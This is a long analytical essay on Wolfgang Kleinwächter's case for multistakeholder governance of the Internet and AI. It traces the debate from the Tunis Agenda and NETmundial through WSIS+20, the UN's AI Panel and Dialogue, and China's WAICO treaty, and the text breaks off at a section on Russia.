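# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on who should govern AI: governments alone, or governments with companies, civil society and engineers

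## Kleinwächter and the dispute over Internet governance, 2005 to 2025

Wolfgang Kleinwächter is a German scholar of Internet policy and professor emeritus at Aarhus University in Denmark. For more than two decades he has taken part in the United Nations' debates about who should make the rules for the Internet. He argues that governments should share this task with companies, civil society and the engineers who run the network, and he now argues the same for artificial intelligence. The dispute about AI took its terms, and many of its institutions and participants, from the older dispute about the Internet.

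### Two ways of making rules

In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society and the technical community all take part in making rules or discussing policy. The technical community means the engineers and organisations that design and run Internet standards, names and addresses. ICANN, the private non-profit body that coordinates the Internet's domain names and addresses, works this way. Kleinwächter points out in *Internet Governance Outlook 2025*, on the website CircleID, that the governments' committee at ICANN is only advisory and that the United States has one vote in it, like every other member.

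In multilateral governance, governments make rules among themselves, usually in a UN body or by treaty, and at most consult others. A clear example is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, where governments decide. In *Internet Governance Outlook 2017* (CircleID, 2017), Kleinwächter acknowledged that the ITU's working groups on Internet policy had opened up a little, but he thought they were still far from multistakeholder.

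The two procedures reflect different ideas of how the Internet is organised. The Berlin think tank SWP describes one as a decentralised network, coordinated openly and voluntarily where needed. In the other, the Internet is a network of sovereign state networks, and users connect across borders through gateways that states control.

The dispute reached the UN because the Internet appeared to many governments to be under the control of the United States, whereas telephone and postal networks had run under international treaties for more than a century, as APNIC Labs' *Internet Governance* recounts. At the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, some governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take charge and others wanted to leave the private sector in the lead. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, appointed a Working Group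 on Internet Governance, which included Kleinwächter, to find a way to resolve the disagreement.

Kleinwächter later sat on ICANN's board from 2013 to 2015, served as special ambassador of the NETmundial Initiative from 2014 to 2016, and became a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which proposed norms of behaviour for states and companies. These posts gave him both a close view of the dispute and a stake in it. He wanted the closed meetings opened, and much of the detail about what happened in and around them comes from him.

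### What governments agreed in Tunis

In November 2005, heads of state adopted the working group's definition of Internet governance unchanged in the Tunis Agenda. Under it, governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the Internet's evolution and use. This was unusual language for a UN summit because, as a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations notes, it does not place governments at the top of a hierarchy.

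Kleinwächter takes three elements from the definition: all groups have to take part, they share both principles and decision-making, and technical and political questions belong together. On the last point, the working group chose a broad definition that included political issues over a narrow one confined to technical management. In a statement to the UN published on CircleID (2024), Kleinwächter recalled "endless discussions" between supporters of the two.

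His later arguments rely mostly on his claim about shared decisions, but the wording supports that claim less firmly than he suggests. "Shared" decision-making procedures could mean that the groups decide together, or that they accept common procedures under which each group still decides in its own role. A government protective of its powers would read it the second way. Kleinwächter has consistently taken the first reading, and his chapter on the definition, in a volume edited by William J. Drake, is titled "Sharing decision making in Internet governance". He also treats openness, transparency and bottom-up procedure as the essence of the definition, though none of those words appears in it. The definition also does not mention the technical community, which he counts as a fourth group.

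The Tunis summit left the role of governments unsettled. As a compromise, it promised "enhanced cooperation", which Kleinwächter calls coded language. Some governments expected it to lead to an intergovernmental Internet council, while others expected it to end the special American role. The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting open to all groups, which discusses but does not negotiate. Kleinwächter explained in CircleID's *UN and the Global Digital Compact* (2023) that the forum's designers deliberately gave it no power to decide because they feared it would otherwise become an intergovernmental battlefield, and hoped that people would speak more freely where nothing was up for decision. This left a gap between the discussions in the forum and the decisions that governments made elsewhere.

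### NETmundial

In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance damaged trust in the Internet and in the United States, which had overseen it. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called for a new approach at the UN General Assembly, and in April 2014 Brazil hosted the NETmundial meeting in São Paulo. The organisers counted 1,480 participants from 97 countries, according to TheDomains (2014).

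The procedure differed from a treaty negotiation. In *NETMundial is over*, Alonso describes how 188 governments and organisations sent in contributions, a committee drawn from the different groups turned them into a draft, and the public posted 1,370 comments on it. Participants then debated the draft for two days at open microphones. The meeting adopted the text by "rough consensus", a practice of Internet engineers in which nobody votes and a few objectors cannot block what nearly everyone else accepts.

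The result was the NETmundial (2014) statement, which contains eight principles, on matters such as human rights, transparency and an unfragmented network, and a roadmap for future work. Both are non-binding, according to its preamble.

Kleinwächter was delighted with NETmundial's text. In *PINGO*, a CircleID post of May 2014 whose title stands for "Principles of INternet GOvernance", he wrote that more than 25 declarations of Internet principles already existed, but each came from a single group or covered only some regions or subjects. NETmundial had produced one text with support from governments, companies, engineers and civil society. He expected it to work by "naming and shaming". Critics could cite its principle on freedom of expression if a government blocked Twitter, or its principle on transparency if governments negotiated an Internet treaty behind closed doors. His model was the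 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, also non-binding, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948 with 48 votes in favour and eight abstentions.

The IGF had shown for nearly ten years that all groups could talk to each other. In February 2015, Kleinwächter wrote in *NETmundial Initiative Taking Positive Steps Forward* that NETmundial showed they could also "produce a concrete outcome". He thought the São Paulo meeting had more or less put into practice the shared decision-making that the Tunis summit had called for.

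Some participants in São Paulo disagreed. The journalist Monika Ermert (2014) titled her report *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"*. Kleinwächter lists Cuba, Russia, Saudi Arabia and India as dissenting, while Ermert's *World internet cup in Brazil* (2014) names Cuba, India and Russia as open opponents. The Russian delegate complained that nobody could tell how the drafting committee had been chosen or why it took some comments and ignored others, and said Russia would not implement the document. India's objection was milder, as its delegate supported much of the substance but had no mandate to sign up before consulting at home.

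Some in civil society, as well as governments, complained about procedure. Robin Gross (2014), who took part for civil society, reported that powerful interests had inserted or weakened text at the last minute on the most controversial points, without consensus or even prior discussion. She still judged the statement a pretty good starting point. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net called the text weak and toothless in *#OurNETmundial!* (2014). The White House (2014), however, found its optimism about the meeting well-founded, and the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, later described the meeting as a breakthrough.

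Kleinwächter compared the declarations that came before NETmundial and found about 70 percent of their principles identical, 20 percent very similar and only 10 percent controversial. His figures suggest that NETmundial mostly wrote down what most parties already accepted. That was an achievement, particularly in a few months, but it did not show that the same method could settle the other 10 percent. He partly conceded this in *PINGO*, where he said it was unclear how the roadmap's disputed items, from net neutrality to mass surveillance, would ever be put into practice.

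In response, ICANN, the World Economic Forum and Brazil's national Internet steering committee proposed a NETmundial Initiative in August 2014 to carry the principles further. Critics feared it would rival the IGF, become a "UN security council for the Internet", or let big business take over. Intellectual Property Watch (2015) reported that the initiative's council asked for comments and received about 40, many of which questioned whether the body was needed at all. In the same article, Kleinwächter defended the initiative, arguing that there were gaps to fill and that, without it, old plans for an intergovernmental Internet council might return at the UN's coming review of the summit.

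The resulting initiative was modest. It would collect information, match problems with solutions and help developing countries take part, but not make policy. Even so, Kleinwächter was most confident in the summer of 2015. In CircleID's *Quintett Leads Net Mundial Initiative (NMI)* (2015), he wrote that the days when "multilateralists" fought bitterly against "multistakeholderists" seemed to be over, though he added that the real stress test, on trade, surveillance and security, was still to come. In February 2016, CircleID (2016) reported the council's plan to hold a review conference in 2019. The next NETmundial took place in 2024.

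### Closed negotiations and a new opponent

In August 2014, months after São Paulo, the UN General Assembly took a different approach when it set the procedure for WSIS+10, the ten-year review of the summit. Governments would negotiate the outcome document, while companies, civil society and engineers would get "informal interactive consultation" in a parallel process.

Kleinwächter's response, "Sailing Backwards" on CircleID (2014), is the angriest of these texts. He asked whether outsiders were now to speak in a "non-negotiation room" while governments sat in another room and ignored them. Much of the post is a history of civil society's access to international meetings, against which the 2014 rules were a retreat. At the Rio summit of 1992 civil society had a tent village outside the building, and in Vienna a year later it had the basement. At the first WSIS summit in 2003 it submitted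 96 proposals for the declaration, found them missing from the draft, and wrote its own declaration. In Tunis its members had no right to negotiate, but they stayed in the room through the final night and could speak through national delegations.

As a remedy, he also suggested that the president of the General Assembly could form a drafting team from all groups, which would write the text after an open call for proposals. Governments would then check it against the summit's criteria without reopening the discussion. He noted that NETmundial had needed three months for its declaration and that the UN had fifteen. Governments did not take this up, probably because they would have lost most of their power to write the document, even though they would still have formally adopted it.

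The review ended in December 2015 with a result he liked. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2016* (2016), he counted among the year's successes the governments' decisions to extend the IGF for ten years and to strengthen the multistakeholder approach. This is slightly at odds with his alarm the year before, since a procedure he considered a step backwards had renewed the IGF, the institution he cared about most.

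By January 2017 the mood had darkened, and two recent events shaped Kleinwächter's outlook for the year. In October 2016 the US government handed its oversight of ICANN's management of the root of the domain name system to ICANN's own community, a change known as the IANA transition. A month later China announced a strict national cybersecurity law. Kleinwächter expected more governments to put borders around "their" Internet, but he refused to describe the conflict as democracy against dictatorship. He observed that some Western governments supported the multistakeholder model only for technical matters, while Chinese officials had begun to speak of "multi-party governance". He saw "hierarchies in networks and networks in hierarchies", and thought the right mixture depended on the issue.

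In the same text, Kleinwächter conceded that governments would take the final decision on trade and sign and ratify the treaties, though he wrote that open discussion in the IGF would help them find better compromises. On cybersecurity, he accepted a purely intergovernmental UN expert group and asked it to listen. This falls well short of sharing decisions and is closer to the consultation he had attacked in 2014, although he would presumably insist that governments must really listen.

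A year later, in CircleID (2018), he turned to a different opponent, unilateralism, which he contrasted with both multilateral and multistakeholder governance. He wrote that "America First" and Chinese "cybersovereignty" both approached the Internet from a national perspective and left little room for compromise. UN talks on cybersecurity had failed in June 2017, and the World Trade Organization had not managed to draft a framework for digital trade that December. If the great powers would not negotiate at all, the dispute over who else should take part mattered less. He now stressed that multilateral and multistakeholder governance were compatible, since treaties would survive but would be increasingly "embedded" in a wider setting.

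In *IGF 13 & Paris Peace Forum*, Kleinwächter, Kettemann and Senges (2018) responded by calling on Europe to lead a "New Deal". They rejected an Internet treaty and proposed a non-binding framework of commitments by states and non-state actors, covering peace in cyberspace, digital development, human rights online, and ethical guidelines for connected devices and AI. They also identified a "growing gap between discussions and decisions", an old weakness of the IGF that now mattered more.

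Kleinwächter (2019) developed the idea further in *Regeln fürs Internet*, published in a German foreign policy journal. He argued that security, trade, human rights and new technology overlapped, yet diplomats negotiated each separately, so a rule on cybersecurity could unintentionally damage trade or privacy. He thought one central negotiation, like those that produced the law of the sea or the Paris climate agreement, would not suit a decentralised network. He wanted a "political protocol" that would make separate negotiations compatible, as the technical protocol TCP/IP does for separate computer networks. He did not say what the protocol would contain or who would follow it. A computer must use TCP/IP to connect, but a government could ignore a political protocol and carry on much as before.

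In the same article he described Tunis as, in effect, a decision to wait and see. Nearly two decades later, crime, disinformation and the threat of cyberwar had convinced even large American companies that the Internet needed a political and legal framework. His emphasis, at least, had shifted too, from how to keep governments from taking over to how to get them to agree at all.

### Back inside the United Nations

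The next chance was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in September 2024. Kleinwächter took part in the consultations and objected at a UN session in April 2023 that "consulting" is not "sharing". Governments increasingly asked other groups for their views, but there was no procedure for this input to influence the final text. He backed a Swiss proposal for drafting teams from all groups, which resembled his own idea from 2014 on a smaller scale. He also accepted that it was for governments to adopt the compact, because the UN is an intergovernmental organisation.

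In February 2024 Kleinwächter attended one of the last rounds of consultation on the compact. Around 50 governments and 50 other speakers each read a three-minute statement. He reported that it was "not really a dialog". Governments alone would negotiate the draft, and nobody planned to open it for public comment. He also worried that the compact might revive the idea of putting the existing institutions under intergovernmental oversight. The final text instead recognised the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for Internet governance issues. It also called for the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

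NETmundial+10, the successor conference in São Paulo in April 2024, tried to supply the missing procedure. The 2014 principles had called for open and inclusive processes, and the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines set out, step by step, how to run one. One step bears directly on Kleinwächter's complaint because it has organisers revise their draft after consultation, report how they considered the contributions, and give their reasons. According to an article about the guidelines on CircleID, contributions disappear into a black box without such feedback. Outsiders still get no vote, but the reporting makes it harder to ignore them quietly and gives anyone a way to check whether organisers took the consultation seriously. The guidelines came too late for the compact, so Kleinwächter hoped that the UN would use them for WSIS+20, the summit's twenty-year review in 2025.

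It did so only in part. Governments and other groups discussed successive drafts in public over several months, and an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board carried views between them. Kleinwächter was a member of the board, as EuroDIG's *Digital Cooperation* page shows. But the final negotiations in December were closed, and the board could not attend even as a silent observer.

The negotiations nearly collapsed, according to Kleinwächter's account in CircleID's *WSIS+20*. By 11 December 2025, most of the draft's 127 paragraphs were in brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that has not been agreed. A third revision failed when governments challenged 55 paragraphs and the United States said it could not support the document. A fourth failed over the weekend. The president of the General Assembly then put together a compromise overnight, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 17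 December, to restrained applause.

Kleinwächter called the outcome "a small light of hope". Governments had made the IGF permanent and reaffirmed the Tunis definition word for word. They had also declined to give the forum a separate governmental track with power to negotiate recommendations, and settled for a dialogue among governments in which all other groups take part. He admitted that this was the least that adversaries could agree on, but thought the text's weakness was probably its strength, since a more ambitious one would have failed. According to a gloomier assessment in Tech Policy Press, the UN's relevance to digital policy was itself in doubt, as power moved to a few large companies and diplomacy to smaller groups of states.

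Kleinwächter's word count deserves less weight than he gives it. He found 51 uses of "multistakeholder" and "stakeholders" in the new document, against 22 in the Tunis Agenda and 19 in the WSIS+10 text, and concluded that the approach had grown stronger. But governments excluded every other stakeholder from the room where they wrote the document. He makes much the same point a few paragraphs later, when he accuses many governments of lip service. The mention of the São Paulo guidelines is also weak evidence, because member states "took note" of them, which in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval.

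His principles had hardly changed. In 2025, as in 2014, he read the Tunis definition as a promise of shared decisions, opposed any new intergovernmental body for the Internet, and objected that governments took in advice without having to answer it. But he was less confident. In 2014 he thought a bitter fight seemed to be over, while in 2025 he saw a process that had merely survived. He also asked less of the UN. In 2014 he wanted a mixed team to write the text and governments to check it. In 2025 he recommended the sounding board, which had published statements but could not enter the negotiating room, as an idea worth considering for future negotiations.

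## Kleinwächter's case for governing AI jointly

In the Global Digital Compact, governments called for two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the AI Panel) consists of 40 experts who report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments and other groups discuss that report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the AI Dialogue), which first met in Geneva in July 2026. That spring, the UN asked companies, civil society and engineers what they expected of the AI Dialogue, and the first round of online consultations attracted 368 requests to speak.

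Kleinwächter sent a written statement to the consultation of 23 April 2026. He published it about a month later in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, below a longer essay on how the UN had handled earlier questions of this kind. He argues there that governments, companies, civil society and the technical community should govern AI together, but admits that the Internet is an incomplete guide to how they should do it.

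### A missing definition

Kleinwächter begins by saying that different players mean different things by "AI governance". He gives examples in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), one of the regular reports he writes for DENIC, the registry of Germany's .de domain. Many people take the term to mean regulation. The EU has passed a law on AI, while he describes the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 as treating governance of any kind as a bureaucratic burden.

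Kleinwächter remembers the same confusion about the Internet before the working group he sat on produced the Tunis definition. He would like AI to have a definition too, and leaves the drafting to the AI Panel.

The AI Panel is an odd choice to define AI governance, because the General Assembly asked it for scientific assessments. The UN summit had explicitly asked the working group to define Internet governance, and its members came from the different groups. A definition like the Tunis one is political because it specifies who takes part. Anyone who accepted a similar definition of AI governance would concede Kleinwächter's main point before discussing any rules, so governments that want to decide alone have good reason to leave the term undefined.

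### What he carries over from the Internet

In May 2026 Kleinwächter called AI governance "a child of Internet governance", according to the transcript in *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026) from EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF. He sees no need to create a wholly new approach, because the IGF has discussed AI since the mid-2010s and one of its working networks has studied how to adapt the Internet's principles to AI. He acknowledges that another school, with roots in business and computer science, considers AI a new phenomenon that needs new principles. But he thinks all three elements he finds in the Tunis definition are relevant to AI.

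Kleinwächter insists most on participation. He writes that neither governments, the private sector, the technical community nor civil society can manage the future of AI alone, and that they have to find compromises that take account of the legitimate interests of everyone involved or affected. If one group tries to dictate what AI governance is, he writes, the result could be "subordination, exploitation and political tyranny".

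Kleinwächter makes a practical argument and one about fairness, and develops neither very far. The practical argument is that no group can govern AI alone. He does not explain what each group lacks, though part of the answer is clear. Governments can pass laws but depend on companies and researchers to understand the systems, while companies have no authority over everyone else. This is a good reason to include developers and experts, but a weaker one to include civil society. For that he needs the argument from fairness, that people whom AI affects should have a say in how it is governed.

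Kleinwächter has applied his warning about domination to companies as well as governments. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), he noted that the treaty founding WAICO, a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai, gives non-state groups no role. He also pointed out that the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU announced on 2 July 2026, has no civil society representatives, although it intends to promote a multistakeholder approach. Its members include presidents, heads of UN agencies and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic.

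Kleinwächter has long read the Tunis definition as a promise of shared decisions, but in the April AI statement he explains sharing as openness. He lists open source, open data, transparency, accountability, inclusion and bottom-up policy development, but does not mention decisions. Three months earlier, in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, he had still called for new models of "shared decision making" in digital policy. A government could accept most of the April list, publish its drafts, listen to everyone and then decide alone.

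Open source is also somewhat hard to reconcile with what he later says about risk. Anyone can copy an openly released AI model, and its developer cannot take it back if it proves dangerous, a problem he does not discuss.

He also wants AI governance to cover both the technology and its political, legal, economic, cultural, ethical and social effects. The comparison with the Internet works well here, because a purely technical definition of AI governance would leave out jobs, elections and war, much as one of Internet governance would have left out surveillance and free speech.

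### Higher risks and the need for regulation

Kleinwächter then concedes two large differences between AI and the Internet. Twenty-five years ago, he says, people saw the Internet mainly as a source of opportunities, and its risks mostly concerned the technical security of networks. AI offers even more opportunities, but its risks are higher and now political.

Kleinwächter borrows a comparison from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. People can use an ordinary knife for good or bad purposes, and rules about the person holding it are mostly enough. Harari compares AI to a knife that can produce other knives, which will escape human control. If Harari is right, AI also needs rules about what people build, because later there may be nobody in control of it.

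Kleinwächter also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel Prize winner, who said that a car without brakes is in trouble on a hill, and a car without a steering wheel is in even more trouble. The brakes stand for the ability to stop an AI system, and the steering wheel for the ability to direct it. Kleinwächter adds that carmakers have to follow regulations on both, and he concludes that AI needs rules "much more than Internet Governance".

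This differs considerably from his earlier view on the Internet, for which he rejected a treaty and relied on non-binding principles and public shaming. Cars became safer partly because states set requirements and keep vehicles that fail them off the road. If AI needs something similar, somebody must have the legal power to impose it, and that mostly means governments. Kleinwächter does not say who would adopt or enforce the rules for AI.

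Kleinwächter also gives up his best example, ICANN, where groups other than governments actually make decisions. He writes that the technical community could run the Internet's daily operations without high risks, as ICANN has shown since the United States ended its oversight in 2016, but he contrasts this with AI. If ICANN's model does not suit AI, the remaining Internet examples are mainly the IGF, which has no power to decide, and NETmundial's way of drafting a text.

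Regulation and joint governance can still go together, and Kleinwächter begins to explain how in his January outlook. He writes that governments will almost unavoidably play a bigger role in Internet governance, and that companies, civil society and engineers will just as unavoidably play a bigger role in public policy. He expects each side to see the other's growing role as a threat, and wants them to clarify their "respective roles and responsibilities". For AI, governments could pass the laws while the others help draft them, write technical standards and check whether companies comply. That would resemble the mixed drafting team he proposed to the UN in 2014, but he has not yet described such an arrangement for AI.

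### Autonomy and weapons

He also concedes that AI differs from the Internet in its autonomy. An institution was always in charge of the Internet's servers, registries and registrars, he says, even where software did some of the routine work. AI systems act with a new degree of independence. His example is a weapon that identifies a person by face recognition and decides to kill.

Kleinwächter demands a "human in the loop" for such decisions, meaning that a person must take part in the decision before the weapon strikes. He appeals to the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and says that handing life-and-death decisions to machines violates a basic principle of humanity. Most of his statement concerns who should make the rules and how, but human control is itself a rule. He would presumably reject a weapon without it even if all the groups had approved the weapon after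 a well-run consultation.

He had already taken this position in August 2025, when he was one of 34 people from 21 countries who signed the Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems. He published the text in CircleID's *Learning from History* (2025). The other signatories included Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's inventors; the cryptographer Martin Hellman; and Peixi Xu, who directs a centre for Internet governance studies at a university in Beijing. They timed the call for the 80th anniversaries of the Potsdam Agreement and the bombing of Hiroshima. They modelled it on the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other scientists urged governments to prevent nuclear war.

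The signatories fear that losing meaningful human control over weapons could make it much easier to resort to violence and could lead to destruction on a scale that existing law was not made for. They do not equate autonomous weapons, which can strike chosen targets, with nuclear weapons, which cause mass destruction. But they point to the disarmament agreements that hostile powers negotiated in the 1960s and 1970s as the way forward. Those agreements were between governments. Kleinwächter wrote in the same article that the whole of society should discuss the question, but he and the other signatories addressed their demand to world leaders.

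Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years, and in his January outlook he described the discussion as moving in circles. The talks have produced guiding principles and a "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit weapons beyond human control and apply the laws of war to the rest. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, to invite states to finish working out the elements of a possible agreement. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the six opposed. In August 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres and Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, renewed their joint appeal for prohibitions and restrictions. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that they did not call for a blanket ban.

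Kleinwächter saw one opportunity for his approach in another resolution, which provided for three days of informal talks on military AI, open to all groups, in Geneva in the summer of 2026. He traced the idea to an expert commission that had recommended multistakeholder participation in the military field. Such talks may produce better proposals, but companies and civil society cannot agree to limits on behalf of Russia or the United States.

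### Why he still looks to the United Nations

Kleinwächter argues that the UN is the natural venue for discussing global AI policy because AI is a universal problem and the UN, "with all its weaknesses", is the most universal political body there is. The alternatives he surveyed for DENIC are narrower. The Global Partnership on AI belongs to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and many developing countries, particularly in Africa, see it as a Western instrument. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 bring together selected governments and companies. In mid-2026 he counted seven platforms for discussing AI, including the UN's and an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, and found little connection between them.

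Kleinwächter concedes that the UN does not have a good record on such questions. In 1946 the General Assembly called freedom of information a fundamental human right and decided to hold a conference on it. It met in Geneva in 1948 but failed because, in his account, the early Cold War blocked any universal agreement. In the 1970s and 1980s, after the arrival of communication satellites, developing countries called for a New World Information and Communication Order at the UN and at UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. The project turned into a conflict between media control and the free flow of information. The United States left UNESCO, and by 1991 the plan was dead.

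Kleinwächter presents WSIS as the success in his history. By the time it began, many governments believed that globalisation could benefit everyone and that other groups should help make policy. They agreed on a common vision of the information society in Geneva, and then on the Tunis definition.

Kleinwächter tells this history to show that the UN can succeed, but it also suggests that success is more likely when the great powers are not in conflict, as they were during both failures but not during WSIS. WSIS was also more open to other groups than the earlier efforts, so these cases cannot show how much the openness contributed. By his own account, zero-sum conflicts between big powers have returned, which makes 2026 look more like 1948 than 2003. His best evidence that the UN can still succeed is that governments reaffirmed the WSIS consensus in December 2025 despite those conflicts, though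 he notes that more than a dozen states expressed dissatisfaction with the text.

A practical advantage of opening the UN's work on AI governance to other groups is that Americans can take part even though their government rejects that work altogether. Kleinwächter doesn't quite make this argument, but he reports facts that support it. Two American scientists sit on the AI Panel, and Microsoft, Google and Meta expressed interest in the panel and the dialogue despite Washington's opposition to both. If only governments had negotiated, an American boycott would probably have kept these scientists and companies out.

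### Liaisons between the AI Panel and the IGF

Kleinwächter also worries in the April statement that as the number of forums grows, they will duplicate each other's work and turn into closed communities. His request here is more modest. He suggests that the AI Panel exchange liaisons with the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, the 40-member body that prepares the IGF's yearly meeting. He knows this practice from ICANN, where the governments' committee and the other groups exchange liaisons.

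The two bodies cover many of the same subjects but share little expertise. Nearly half the sessions at the 2025 IGF in Norway dealt with AI. Kleinwächter found only one Internet expert on the AI Panel, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who had earlier co-chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel. He saw a similar lack of AI expertise on the advisory group. Liaisons would help each body know what the other was doing, but they would not give companies, civil society or engineers any power over the panel's findings or how governments use them.

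He repeated the proposal from the floor at EuroDIG in Brussels on 27 May 2026, and the rapporteurs included it in the meeting's official messages. The EuroDIG text wrongly credits the WSIS+20 review with creating the AI Panel, which came out of the Global Digital Compact. This error lends some support to his complaint that there are too many processes to follow. In his next report for DENIC, he described the proposal as "non-voting liaisons". The EuroDIG text does not include the term "non-voting", which he may have added to reassure both bodies.

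In April, Kleinwächter called liaisons the easiest way to connect the two bodies. The IGF's advisory group met in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June and postponed its discussion of them. At the same meeting it approved a policy network on AI, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026). The group met four more times in July and August, and Kleinwächter does not mention liaisons in his account of those meetings.

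## The rival positions of China, Russia and the United States

Three weeks after the IGF's advisory group met in Nairobi, 29 governments signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China, which had proposed it, wants governments to govern AI together as equals. Russia supports WAICO, but has spent much longer trying to put the Internet under the control of governments. The United States wants no global body to govern AI, regardless of who its members are. Kleinwächter's DENIC reports mostly describe these positions without arguing against them, so his objections come largely from his other texts.

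### China's case for equality among states

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for WAICO in July 2025 together with a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study from shortly before the signing. The Action Plan's principles include development, safety, open cooperation and respect for sovereignty. In it, China also backs the UN's AI Panel and AI Dialogue and calls for helping poorer countries build up their own AI. Perhaps surprisingly, the last point favours a multistakeholder model of governance, but it mainly invites companies and researchers to exchange experience and cooperate, and gives them no share in decisions.

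China's argument is strongest on unequal access to AI. In 2025 Africa accounted for one percent of the world's AI research, and four countries had half of the continent's 170 data centres, according to figures in DENIC. When companies, engineers and civil society all speak for themselves, a country with big AI companies and rich universities has many representatives, while a poor country may have only its diplomats. If all states count equally, the poor country has at least a formal claim to be heard. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is fragmented.

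In June 2026 the Chinese government published a white paper in which, by Kleinwächter's account, China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, favours open-source development, and rejects exclusion and technology monopolies. He calls it an AI white paper, but its title, given as *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), suggests a much broader subject. CGTN (2026) reported that Chinese officials presented WAICO as a step towards multilateralism and as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

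President Xi Jinping repeated the point about monopolies in Shanghai in July, saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". UN Secretary-General Guterres, who also spoke there, agreed that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His remarks help China's case, although he was referring to a seat at the UN's AI Dialogue.

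### The Shanghai treaty

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Kleinwächter had called the planned body "non-governmental" in his DENIC report for April to June, then "intergovernmental" in the next one. The first description was probably a slip, since he also reported that China's leaders were seeking other governments' support for the body.

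WAICO's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By the end of August WAICO had 38 members, none of them Western. China was the first member to ratify the treaty. Its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

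Two signatories, Brazil and Kenya, are awkward for Kleinwächter. Brazil hosted NETmundial, his favourite example of joint drafting, and Kenya will host the IGF in December 2026. Neither government seems to think it has to choose between the two models. They may simply want Chinese technology and training, and WAICO makes this easy because its members remain free to cooperate with anyone else.

The treaty runs to nine pages and covers WAICO's organs, decision-making and membership. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a summary of the treaty by China's state broadcaster, mentions sovereign equality and consultation but describes neither the organs nor a voting rule. The members' equality depends largely on that rule. If each member has one vote and the majority decides, the ten African founders would easily outvote China. If decisions require consensus, any member can block them, but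 a small state that depends on Chinese technology would probably hesitate to do so.

Kleinwächter writes that the treaty provides no role for non-state representatives. The Chinese summary is consistent with this, since it mentions only states as members and only the UN and other international and regional organisations as partners. Members could still create an advisory committee later, but outsiders would then have a place only if the governments chose to give them one.

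Kleinwächter's general objection that no group can manage AI alone applies particularly well to WAICO's work on technical standards. The RCC, a regional communications body to which Russia belongs, lists harmonising these standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Companies and engineers build these systems and know where they are incompatible, so governments could agree on a standard without them but would have trouble writing a good one.

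The objection matters less for the rest of WAICO's work, which is mostly training, joint research and matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it. China has promised that WAICO will not put unnecessary constraints on its members' AI development. This probably makes joining more attractive, but it also makes WAICO unlikely to provide the brakes and steering wheel that Kleinwächter wants for AI. Even if it included civil society, a body that avoids constraining its members would do little to control dangerous systems.

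Kleinwächter also reports that many authoritarian African states are particularly interested in Chinese surveillance software. He doesn't develop the point, but it is a better reason to include civil society than the ones in his April statement. Equality among states doesn't help people whose governments buy this software to monitor them, and those governments have no reason to complain on their behalf.

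China could reply that opening a process to everyone does not make the participants equal. ICANN, the multistakeholder body that Kleinwächter most often praises, received more than 1,600 applications for new Internet domains in its 2026 round. He reports in DENIC that only 56 came through ICANN's support programme, which was meant to keep the gap between rich and poor countries from widening, while a single company group submitted 316. This is a fair criticism of ICANN, but it supports paying for poorer participants to take part. China would need a further argument for leaving non-state groups out.

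China's complaint about fragmentation is harder to reconcile with its founding of WAICO. Kleinwächter had already counted seven disconnected platforms for AI, including the Chinese proposal, and the UN had just opened a dialogue for every state. The study from before the signing argues that WAICO would fill a position that no global body now holds, and that it gives AI governance "a second center of gravity". China says it wants to strengthen the UN's role through WAICO, and it may be sincere, but a second centre can also draw governments' attention and money away from the UN.

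### Russia and the Internet's critical resources

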